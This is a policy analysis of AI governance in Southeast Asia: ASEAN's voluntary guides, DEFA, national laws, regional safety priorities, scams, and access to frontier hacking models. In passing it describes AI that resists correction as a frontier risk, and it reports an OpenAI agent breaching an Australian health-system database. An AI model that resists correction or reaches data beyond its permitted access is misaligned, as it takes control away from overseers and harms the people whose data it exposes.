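Singapore led the development of the Guide, according to ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an entry in the UN agency's database of AI projects. The text reflects this, as its four areas have the same names, in the same order, as those in the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore issued in 2019 and revised in 2020. The Guide also takes its grid of probability and severity and its three degrees of human involvement from that framework.

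ASEAN also drew on UNESCO's and the European Union's work on AI ethics. It used seven principles, compared with Singapore's two, and added recommendations for governments and examples from the region's companies. Even so, several of the practical tools it recommends are Singaporean, including a self-assessment guide for companies and the fairness tests in AI Verify, a testing framework.

Singapore's influence on the Guide is easier to trace than influence on the Seoul statement's wording on linguistic diversity, because Singapore's earlier text is public and readers can compare the two documents. Singapore had a finished framework when its neighbours wanted regional guidance, so it could start the discussion with a draft.

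### Generative AI and the Responsible AI Roadmap

The 2024 Guide dealt only briefly with generative AI. ASEAN listed six risks, including false answers, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and recommended adapting the Guide to cover them. Within a year, ASEAN (2025) published a supplement, the Expanded Guide, with policy recommendations in the same nine areas as a generative AI framework that Singapore had published in May 2024.

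Three of the areas bear directly on safety. On testing, ASEAN recommends that both the developer and outsiders check a model, using common methods so that the results are comparable. On incident reporting, it recommends that companies have a process for reporting failures and fixing them. It also recommends research on safety and alignment, which is work on making models behave as people intend. The other areas include security and content provenance, which covers ways to show where a picture or text came from and whether AI made it.

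These recommendations are also voluntary, according to *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) in The Jakarta Post. Voluntary status weakens incident reporting more than it weakens the other recommendations. A company may well pay for a test because its customers ask for one, but it has strong reasons not to report an embarrassing failure, even though regulators most need to hear about the worst incidents.

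The Expanded Guide also covers frontier and systemic risks, as The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* reported. ASEAN put these risks under a heading that ends "for Future Consideration".

The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (ASEAN, 2025) is for governments. It builds on the Guide and on an earlier comparison of how ready each member was, and aims to align national AI plans with regional ones such as DEFA. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from ERIA, a research institute that works with ASEAN, says the Roadmap gives policymakers step-by-step guidance suited to each member's needs and capabilities. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted* lists better AI skills in the public sector among the Roadmap's priorities.

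Accounts of the plan's status conflict. Chua and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that ASEAN had not endorsed it. But Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, said that the digital ministers had approved it in January, together with the Expanded Guide, while Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 5 March. Kao should know, as ASEAN's secretary-general, but if the adoption date is in dispute, the plan has probably not changed much in national ministries. ASEAN AI SAFE, the new safety network, is now responsible for carrying it out, according to Antara's *ASEAN's 2045 vision powered by technology transformation*.

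### What DEFA adds

DEFA is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and it covers AI along with data flows, electronic payments and cybersecurity, according to Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. Singapore's trade ministry said it will enter into force 180 days after the signing, according to Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, so it should take effect on 13 May 2027. It will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

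States still have steps to complete before then. For example, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the country would have to ratify the agreement.

Nobody outside government could check what the ministers had signed, because ASEAN had not published the text by 15 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). Civil society groups had asked for the text in September, when they also called for stronger protection of privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate, Liang (2026) reported in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*. Labour groups criticised the secrecy again at the signing, according to Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page.

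The negotiating documents suggest that DEFA's provisions on AI are mild. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics" and aimed to set up ways for regulators to cooperate on standards and regulations. In a summary ASEAN (2026) issued when the talks ended, AI again appears as an example of emerging technologies, near the end of a list of topics. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, examined the agreement in November 2025, when negotiators had settled most of it. Its *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) concluded that the AI provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice but "lack binding obligations".

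If the final text is similar, DEFA will require member states to talk to one another about AI, but it won't require them to have models tested or require companies to report incidents.

Another clause could matter more for AI safety. JETRO expected DEFA to protect companies from having to disclose their source code, with exceptions for national security. If a regulator in Manila suspected that the loan software discriminated against women and asked to inspect the code, the supplier could cite the treaty and refuse. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a similar protection, but it lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation. Whether DEFA has the same exception is one of the first things to check in the published text.

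DEFA could still help with interoperability. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that countries that are ready can go ahead with an initiative and let others join later. Under this approach, three or four states could in principle accept one another's AI test reports. The early projects Gan named were digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, so AI will probably have to wait. But Singapore intends to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*.

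### National laws and drafts

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations that carry out AI activities in Vietnam, except for systems that serve only defence, security or cryptography. It has three risk classes:

- High-risk systems could do significant harm to people's lives, health or rights, to the public interest or to national security.
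- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI.
- Low-risk systems are all the rest.

Suppliers classify the risk of their own systems and must notify the science ministry if it is medium or high. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before anyone uses it. Companies with systems already running on 1 March 2026 have a year to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The loan software would get the longer period.

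Other governments have moved more slowly, and several began with voluntary guidance much like ASEAN's. The table compares Vietnam's law with texts from three neighbours.

| State | Text | Legal force | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, passed December 2025 | Binding | Need a contact point in Vietnam for high-risk systems, and in some cases a local office or representative |
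| Thailand | Draft principles for an AI law, put out for comment in 2025 | Proposal | Would need a legal representative in Thailand for high-risk systems |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, September 2024 | Voluntary | No specific duty |
| Indonesia | Ministry circular on AI ethics, December 2023 | Guidance | No specific duty |

Malaysia and Indonesia have both planned to go beyond guidance. Malaysia's government started work on an AI bill and aimed to have it ready by mid-2026. In August 2025, Indonesia's communications ministry invited comments on a national AI roadmap and ethics guidelines, intended as the basis for presidential regulations. In the Philippines, members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, and the National Privacy Commission explained in December 2024 how the existing data privacy law applies to AI.

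ASEAN's Guide lists six national data laws, one each from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. A bank that feeds customers' data into loan software without a legal basis breaks a binding law in any of these countries, whether or not the AI rules are binding.

The drafts may also make interoperability harder. Vietnam uses one national list of high-risk systems, while the Thai proposal would have each sector's regulator draw up its own. The same loan software could therefore be high-risk in Vietnam but not in Thailand, and a conformity assessment required in one country would have no equivalent in the other.

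### The EU's tour of Asia in 2023

The European Union tried to persuade Asian governments to adopt binding AI rules while it was still negotiating its own AI Act. Reuters reported in July 2023 that EU officials had held talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines. The EU hoped its law would become a model for others, as its data protection law had. The reception was lukewarm, and many of the governments preferred to wait to see how the technology developed.

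In October 2023, Reuters reported that ASEAN was preparing a voluntary guide and had sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. When the Guide came out, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised its "light-touch" approach as more pragmatic than the EU's. The council represents American companies, which would have borne much of the cost of binding rules.

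But the EU had more influence through its example than through its visits. Two years later, Vietnam modelled parts of its law on the AI Act. Governments that waited also had some reason to, since the European Commission itself proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Arguments for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules often point to the gap between rich and poor members. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing in The National Law Review, consider guidance a healthy balance for a region where many markets are still at an early stage of digital development. A binding ASEAN rule on loan software, for example, would require every member to have officials who can evaluate a fairness test. Laos and Timor-Leste would either ignore the rule or copy another country's decisions.

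This is a good argument against one binding rule for all eleven members at once. It is not a reason for Singapore or Malaysia to do without a law, since both could enforce one. ASEAN could also let members join a binding rule when they are ready, as Gan says DEFA does for digital trade.

The second argument concerns investment, because a government may worry that strict regulation will lead AI companies to open their offices in a neighbouring country instead. This worry seems exaggerated for a law like Vietnam's, which applies based on where a company offers its system. A supplier that moves from Hanoi to Kuala Lumpur must still comply if it wants Vietnamese customers. However, it could stop selling in Vietnam altogether, and a small market such as Cambodia or Brunei has more reason to fear that companies will leave.

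Getting all ASEAN members to agree seems to take up most of the time, whether or not the text is binding. Voluntary rules are therefore not always as fast as they are supposed to be. The original Guide, which is voluntary, came out three years after ministers had promised it, while Vietnam published a draft of its AI law in the autumn of 2025 and passed it that December. ASEAN did extend the Guide to cover generative AI in less than a year, whereas DEFA took three years and two months from the start of negotiations to the signing.

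Some business leaders see the lack of common rules as an advantage. *Advancing Responsible AI*, from the ASEAN Business Advisory Council (ASEAN-BAC), argues that the bloc's strength lies in aligning "values and action" rather than in harmonising policy. Such alignment does little to help a company that answers to three regulators for one product, because Malaysia and Thailand, for example, could both value fairness and still each require a $40,000 test.

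### Arguments for binding rules

Critics of the Guide object first that nobody enforces it. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) calls for binding AI rules in ASEAN and warns of a widening governance gap and fragmented regulation. Some politicians have also wanted binding rules. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. The binding text ASEAN produced in 2026 was DEFA.

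Without enforcement, the Guide's effect is hard to determine. Banks that follow it keep their risk assessments in their own files, and no authority collects them. ASEAN can point to firms with good procedures, such as Aboitiz, but those firms volunteered as examples and may well have had the procedures without the Guide. As a modest remedy, a few central banks could ask the lenders they supervise each year whether they use the Guide and what they changed because of it.

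Critics also suspect that technology companies shaped the text. Companies did see a draft, and ASEAN advertised the result as "business-friendly" in The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest*. Contact has continued since, and *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists Microsoft and Google among the group's partners.

None of this proves that the companies changed anything. The core of the Guide was already in Singapore's 2020 framework, so comments on a 2023 draft cannot explain it, although Singapore had also consulted companies on that framework. The companies could still have had a clause removed or prevented a stricter one. Finding out would require the 2023 draft and the companies' comments, which ASEAN could publish.

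The most serious AI safety objection to the Guide is that it puts no duties on foreign developers. Most of its tasks fall to the organisation using the model, such as a bank in Kuala Lumpur, even though a company abroad may have trained the model and may be the only one able to correct it. Data laws help only where personal data are involved. The Expanded Guide covers developers of generative AI, but it is also voluntary.

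Under Vietnam's law, if high-risk loan software from a foreign supplier starts refusing creditworthy applicants, the ministry can go to the supplier's contact point in Vietnam and threaten to keep the software off the market. But the company that built the underlying model may have no dealings with Vietnam.

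## What "AI safety" means in the region and in Western-led agendas

An official in Hanoi who checks loan software and a researcher in London who tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon might both say they work on AI safety. They mean different things by the term, and which meaning is used affects which risks international bodies study first.

The narrow sense of "AI safety" covers only severe harm from frontier models. For example, a criminal might use such a model to attack a power grid, or the model might pursue an aim nobody gave it and resist correction. The broad sense also covers the harms AI already causes, including those from old or simple systems.

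Suppose a chatbot mistranslates a Khmer word and tells a rice farmer in Cambodia to use ten times the right amount of pesticide. That is a safety failure only in the broad sense, because the harm, though serious for the farmer, is limited and any weak model could cause it. A frontier model that explains how to make a nerve agent fails in both senses. Every failure in the narrow sense is also a failure in the broad sense, so people who prefer different senses can agree that something is harmful but disagree about what to work on first. An institute with ten testers, for example, has to decide how many should test whether models help make nerve agents and how many should test for errors in Khmer.

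The word "security" causes further confusion. Chua and colleagues use "AI security" to mean protecting an AI system against outside attack, while the "security" in the name of Britain's AI Security Institute refers to national security and crime.

### Risks named at Bletchley, by scientists and by ASEAN

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 set the direction for much of the Western-led work. Governments at the Bletchley summit also started a scientific report on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which appeared in February 2026.

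The table compares both documents with three ASEAN texts: the ASEAN Guide, the Expanded Guide on generative AI, and a January 2025 declaration in which members promised to cooperate more closely against online scams (Ahmad, 2025, *ASEAN Signs Bangkok Digital Declaration to Fight Cyber Scams*).

| Risk | Bletchley Declaration | International AI Safety Report 2026 | ASEAN texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named | Own section | Frontier risks as a group, "for Future Consideration" |
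| Biological and chemical weapons | Biotechnology named | Own section | Guide excludes military uses |
| Cyberattack | Named | Own section | Guide covers protecting AI systems from attack |
| Fraud | Only "deceptive content" | Section on AI-generated content and crime | Deepfakes in the Guide, scams in the 2025 declaration |
| Disinformation | Named | Section on influence and manipulation | False answers and deepfakes in the Guide |
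| Poor performance in local languages | Not named | Mentioned as a limit of current systems | Indirectly, under fairness |
| Job losses | Employment is among the areas at risk | Own section | Guide asks employers to help staff adapt |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Not named | No section of its own | Guide recommends that suppliers share information |

Bengio and colleagues give six of the eight risks, including fraud and jobs, their own sections. Their list is therefore closer to ASEAN's than the label "frontier" suggests, but the emphasis is different, as they devote eight pages to loss of control and five to AI-generated content and crime.

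Both Western-led documents give the least attention to local languages and dependence on foreign suppliers. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries, but did not treat reliance on a few foreign companies as a danger. A country that trains frontier models at home, mostly on text in its own language, has little reason to worry about either problem.

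Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope between editions. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and included a section on market concentration in AI, which comes close to the question of dependence. They limited the 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel.

The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers both senses of safety. Its seven areas include security, economic effects, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, warned at the release that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from more capable systems. Governments that find the Bletchley agenda too narrow can now turn to the panel as well.

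The ASEAN column needs careful reading because the Guide is advice for companies that use AI. A Malaysian bank has no reason to plan for biological weapons, so their absence from the Guide does not show that ASEAN's governments think them unimportant. The leaders' own wording is vague. The opening of the declaration that created the ASEAN AI Safety Network mentions AI's potential and "mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025), which could refer to any row in the table.

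### What the roundtables found

Two studies from 2025 looked more closely at how people in the region see these risks. Chua and colleagues based theirs on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025. Over 1,000 people took part. The more than 30 panellists included former ministers, agency directors, academics and company staff, with at least one from each of the eleven countries. The researchers then filled gaps with documents, up to June 2025.

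They call AI safety a "nebulous" concept and define it broadly as designing, deploying, governing, controlling and using AI in ways that prevent unintended harm. Their definition includes fairness, transparency and accountability, and they pay particular attention to whether a country's institutions are ready to manage risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, similarly tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness" in a foreword to the 2026 scientific report.

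If "unintended" is read strictly, the definition could leave out cybercrime, which Chua and colleagues themselves list among the immediate concerns of Myanmar and Timor-Leste. A scammer who uses a chatbot to rob a pensioner intends the harm, even if the chatbot's developer does not.

They also divide risks into catastrophic and societal ones. Catastrophic risks are unlikely but enormous, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Societal risks are more ordinary, such as lost jobs, misinformation and tension between communities. Several of the most pressing risks of 2026 fall between the two. For example, an AI-assisted attack that shut a country's hospitals for a week would be far worse than ordinary misinformation but far less severe than the end of civilisation.

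Chua and colleagues report four themes:

- **Shared interest, different worries.** Every government sees AI as important. Malaysia wants it to help the country reach high-income status, while the Philippines worries about its large outsourcing industry, where AI could replace many workers. Vietnam puts data protection and cyber security first because of its geopolitical position.
- **Pragmatism.** Governments adapt foreign rules to save time and try to balance safety with business. Safety usually comes second, because the economic gains look more certain than the science of frontier risk.
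- **Diversity that helps and hinders.** Members can learn from one another's experiments, but different priorities make agreement by consensus slow.
- **Common weaknesses.** These include poor data, weak cyber security, small budgets, too few specialists and policies that ministries announce but do not carry out.

The roundtables are good evidence of what policy specialists in each country consider urgent. They are weaker evidence of what governments as a whole think, because officials who consider AI safety a distraction probably didn't attend.

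### What the public told pollsters

The policy brief *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) starts with public opinion, using the 2021 World Risk Poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries. It compares their answers with published rankings of national AI governance and also draws on consultations with 23 specialists and other interested parties.

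In Southeast Asia, 33 per cent of respondents thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent worldwide. Malaysians, Cambodians and Indonesians were more worried than hopeful, while people in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were more confident. Across the region, 36 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women expected AI to help. This six-point gap is close to the worldwide gap of seven points, but the gap in Cambodia was much wider. People who were very worried about theft of their personal data tended to expect less benefit from AI.

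The poll took place before ChatGPT existed, and its question described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", so many respondents may have pictured a factory robot. The poll also covered only whether AI would help or harm, so it cannot be used to compare Southeast Asians' fear of fraud with their fear of loss of control.

Roupakia and colleagues found more optimism about AI in countries with better AI governance and more capacity to carry it out. They take this as a sign that visible competence builds trust. That is plausible, but countries with good AI rules also tend to be richer and have better public services, and either could explain the optimism.

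Their policy review found that national policies in the region often mention human-centred values but rarely provide a way to override, repair or retire a system that goes wrong. A procedure for switching off faulty software would help with a biased welfare system today and with a dangerous autonomous agent later. Much of the work on present harms also helps with future risks, so a ministry can start on it without first settling how to define AI safety.

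### The case for a gap in priorities

Many critics of the Western-led agenda use such findings to argue that norms Western-led bodies write without Southeast Asia will suit the region badly. They reason that these bodies base their priorities on frontier risks, while people in the region face other harms first.

The claim about Western-led bodies is true of the Bletchley summit. In the text that the UK government published, governments at the summit described bias, privacy and fairness as "critically important" but limited their own agenda to frontier risk. The claim is less true of the West in general. The EU's AI Act, for example, addresses present harms by treating software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

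Britain and the United States have also changed their agendas since then. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. But the dangers it would study still included fraud and child sexual abuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with a focus on what the US government called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A Thai official who wants help with fraud now has more in common with the British government than in 2023, but would do better to approach the European Union for help with bias.

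There is good evidence that people in the region encounter other harms first. On 10 January 2026, Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to make fake nude pictures from photographs. It was the first country to do so, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. These governments had spent years on voluntary AI guidance, but they acted quickly once a present harm was obvious.

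Americans and Britons, like Southeast Asians, are far more likely to receive a scam call than to be harmed by an AI-designed pathogen. But the US government can pay for both a body to test frontier AI and consumer protection, while a ministry in Timor-Leste may have to choose between them.

Some governments in the region already work on frontier risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts on its website, includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. According to the trade publication SAPinsider, Indonesia and Malaysia have started to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks as a policy issue, but have not issued binding orders on the scale that some other Asian governments have. Southeast Asian governments therefore disagree about priorities, much as Western ones do.

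### Scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

Priorities seem to differ most on fraud. Criminal groups run guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where workers contact strangers online and persuade them to send money, often by pretending to be a romantic partner or an investment adviser. Traffickers brought many of the workers there with false job offers, and guards may beat those who refuse to work.

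In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 2023 losses to scams in East and Southeast Asia at between $18 billion and $37 billion. The lower figure is roughly the size of the Laotian economy. The harm also extends beyond the region. The US government estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in Southeast Asia.

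These figures cover fraud of all kinds, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of it depends on AI. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams well documented but note that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Manantan, in *The AI Paradox*, argues that generative AI has sped up the industry by giving criminals new ways to refine their deceptions and run them across borders. Manantan adds that the region's economic plans create openings for these criminals, as ASEAN is linking its members' payment systems while it brings in DEFA. Faster cross-border payments are convenient for criminals as well as small exporters.

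A gang that wanted to scam people in Vietnam once needed workers who could write convincing Vietnamese. Now a worker who speaks only Mandarin can carry on the conversation with a good AI chatbot's help, and software can fake a face or voice for a video call. Speakers of Lao and Khmer may still have a little protection because models write those languages less well, but they will lose it as the models improve.

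International AI safety bodies have mostly left AI-enabled scams to police forces, banks and telecoms regulators, for sensible reasons. Scammers don't need a frontier model, because older models that anyone can download write romance-scam messages well enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such models after release and that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Testing models at a safety institute also would not free workers held in scam compounds in Myanmar.

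The region's main responses therefore come from outside AI policy. ASEAN's digital ministers began working on scams well before the AI safety network existed. In June 2026 Interpol, the international police organisation, called for a whole-of-society approach to detecting and deterring cybercrime, according to The Star's *More measures needed to strengthen response against cybercrime* (2026). Singapore plans to introduce a national tool in 2027 that blocks known phishing and malware sites.

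When a gang uses a company's online chatbot, the company, unlike the police, can see the gang's prompts and close its accounts, and it can tell investigators what it found. A safety institute could measure how much help each model gives a would-be scammer in Thai or Burmese. This would add only a little work to the testing that frontier bodies already do, so fraud is a fair way to judge whether they will take up a regional concern.

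### Frontier hacking tools and early access

Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They used evidence published before December 2025, and the technology soon improved. In early April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. In tests, it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system built for security.

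Anthropic instead gave Mythos to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page describes the scheme as a head start for defenders and names Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the first partners. Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

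Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that such a release changes what AI governance is about. Governments had been debating principles, but now also had to ask who would get a dangerous model first and who would be left to deal with the consequences.

Southeast Asian authorities had to respond to an AI model they may never have seen. On 15 April, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency urged organisations to install patches for all serious flaws, require more than a password to log in, and remove access rights that staff did not need, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*. The Star's *Asia regulators raise scrutiny on banks amid Mythos AI fears* (2026) reported the following week that the country's financial regulator was pressing banks to fix security weaknesses in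 their systems. These are standard precautions that a government can recommend without access to the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* named seven of the countries, none of them in Southeast Asia: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. According to *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders*, in the Australian publication Information Age, Anthropic would not give the publication a full list. At least eight countries were left unnamed, so it is not publicly known whether the new group included a Southeast Asian government or firm.

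Organisations without access still benefit when Apple or Cisco patches a product they use. But they have to install the patch, which also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital in Vientiane takes 30 days to install a patch, and an attacker with a capable model needs one day to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 29 days. Before such models, the attacker might have needed three weeks, and the hospital would have been exposed for nine days.

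This is a frontier risk in the narrow sense, and it is most serious for networks with few people to defend them. Chua and colleagues cite the 2024 ransomware attack on Indonesia's national data centre. A country without an AI developer may be in more danger here, because it learns of new capabilities late and repairs its systems slowly. That would weaken the gap argument, which depends on frontier risks being mainly a concern for rich countries with AI developers.

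### Who controls the head start

South Korea offers a model for smaller states. Its internet security agency joined Anthropic's scheme on 3 June, and the government had set up a channel to pass information about flaws and patches to 28,000 companies, the armed forces and the intelligence service. Through such a channel, one agency with access can help thousands of organisations without it. An agency in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur could do the same for its neighbours if the supplier allowed it to share its findings.

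Direct access to Mythos would be less useful to most governments in the region. Someone has to run the model on a ministry's software, judge which of the flaws it finds matter, and fix them. Anthropic also expects partners to meet its security requirements, which a ministry with weak defences is likely to fail. Laos, for example, would gain more from prompt warnings and two engineers to install patches than from access to the model.

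The US government also influences access. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Officials had reasons to be careful, but a bank in Manila that relies on such a model for cyber defence could lose access because of a decision in which the Philippines had no part. Neither Western-led risk list includes this dependence on foreign suppliers.

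Singapore's government accepts that someone should control access to cutting-edge AI security tools. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported on 13 October that K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, compared these tools to powerful weapon systems and asked whether anyone would hand such weapons out widely. His comparison supports Anthropic's caution, but it doesn't settle whether a company in San Francisco should decide which countries receive the tools.

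### Which outside norms suit the region badly

Some norms written without Southeast Asia's involvement still suit the region. If American and British officials persuade developers to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, people in Laos are safer too, and involving a Laotian delegate would hardly improve the check. Southeast Asian governments can accept such norms and spend their effort elsewhere.

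Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each nominated someone to the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues on the scientific report, and AI Safety Asia reviewed a draft. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and none of the report's writers is listed with an institution in Southeast Asia. That may help explain why the report gives so little space to language, although the narrower scope of the 2026 edition is enough to explain this on its own.

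A norm works poorly when it depends on local conditions that the people who wrote it do not know. Developers may promise to test a model's safeguards before release, but if they test only in English, they learn little about how the model answers a scammer who writes in Thai. If a rule requires American developers to warn only their own government, a hospital in Jakarta could be left waiting for the US government to pass the warning on.

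Incident reporting came under active discussion in 2026 after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-system database. Shanmugam told reporters that he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and that Singapore and many other countries mainly wanted to be told immediately what had happened when something went wrong. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that several countries made this request to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed meeting during Singapore's annual cyber conference.

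Cambodia's minister had made a similar request in Geneva three months earlier, calling for joint monitoring of AI incidents. A rule that incidents be reported promptly would help both governments deal with scams as well as frontier hacking. But Singapore could raise such a rule with the companies in person, while Cambodia had to make its request in one of many speeches at a UN meeting.

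## Speaking as a bloc: consensus and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

Cambodia and Singapore both want to hear quickly when an AI system made abroad goes wrong. They asked for this separately in 2026, but they could have asked together with the nine other members of ASEAN. Such a request would be a common position, a view that member governments agree on and present to outsiders.

A common rule, by contrast, applies inside ASEAN. If all eleven members required banks to report AI failures to a regulator within three days, that would be a common rule. Members can also set up a shared secretariat, whose staff might collect incident reports, organise training or draft a common position, but only governments can adopt that position.

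ASEAN can have any of these without the others. Its members have different environmental laws, yet they were preparing joint statements for this year's UN conferences on climate and biodiversity, according to the chair's statement from the May summit in Cebu (ASEAN, 2026). On AI safety, they approved a network with a planned secretariat before settling what, if anything, to ask of frontier developers.

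### What members gain by acting together

The usual argument for a common position is that states have more influence as a bloc. The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia (KRI, 2025) argues that a united bloc of 700 million people would do better in negotiations with stronger states and large technology companies. It also points out that AI harms such as online scams cross borders, so a Malaysian regulator cannot protect Malaysians by acting only in Malaysia.

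The bloc's influence depends on its largest members. About 40 per cent of Southeast Asians live in Indonesia, so a joint position without Indonesia would represent roughly 420 million people.

Members could also share the work of attending meetings. A small ministry that sent two officials to each of the eight main AI meetings of 2026 would have needed about 128 working days. If all eleven governments did this, they would need 1,408 days. If one ASEAN team went instead, and each government spent ten days reading its reports and sending it instructions, the total would fall to 238 days.

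The smallest states would gain the most from such a team. Timor-Leste can hardly send an engineer to every drafting session of a technical standards body, but it could help instruct one sent by ASEAN. Singapore would gain the least, because it already has its own seat in most of these forums. It would have to agree on a position with the ten other members, and might end up asking for less than it would have alone.

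Even a firm common position may not persuade the states it is aimed at. In 1995 Southeast Asian governments signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, with a protocol in which the nuclear-armed states would promise to respect it. In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders were still inviting those states to sign. ASEAN's members agree on this and have pressed for it for three decades, but the nuclear-armed states have been able to put off signing. The United States and China, where the frontier AI developers are based, could also put off a request on AI.

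### Eleven governments and one reporting duty

Consensus also limits what the members can ask for. Suppose they negotiate a duty for companies to report AI incidents, and rate its strictness from 0 to 10. At 0, there is no duty. At 2, companies report if they wish, and ministries share information once a year. At 5, companies must tell their national regulator within 30 days. At 8, they have three days, and the regulator passes the report to the other members. At 10, they must report within 24 hours or face heavy fines.

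Suppose each of eleven governments would accept duties up to a certain strictness, and their limits are 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. These numbers are illustrative and do not stand for particular countries. The average limit is about 5.5, but under consensus the duty can be no stricter than 2, because the government with that limit would object, even though the other ten would all accept a stricter one.

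| How members decide | Strictest duty that can pass | Members covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all eleven | 2 | 11 |
| Consensus, with the least willing member opting out | 3 | 10 |
| Consensus, with the three least willing opting out | 5 | 8 |
| The four most willing go ahead alone | 7 | 4 |
| Majority vote that binds everyone | 6 | 11 |

The last row is how a parliament might decide, and ASEAN has no such procedure.

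A government may have a low limit because it dislikes the duty or because it cannot carry it out. In the second case, its neighbours can help. If the member at 2 has no inspectors and others pay to train three, its limit might rise to 5. The text could then rise only to 3, the next lowest limit, unless the neighbours helped that member too.

Diplomats also use vague wording to get past a low limit. They might agree on a duty at level 5 and add that each member will apply it "in accordance with national circumstances". The least willing government can then sign and still act as if the duty were set at level 2. This keeps the bloc together, but a company cannot tell from the text what it must do in any given country.

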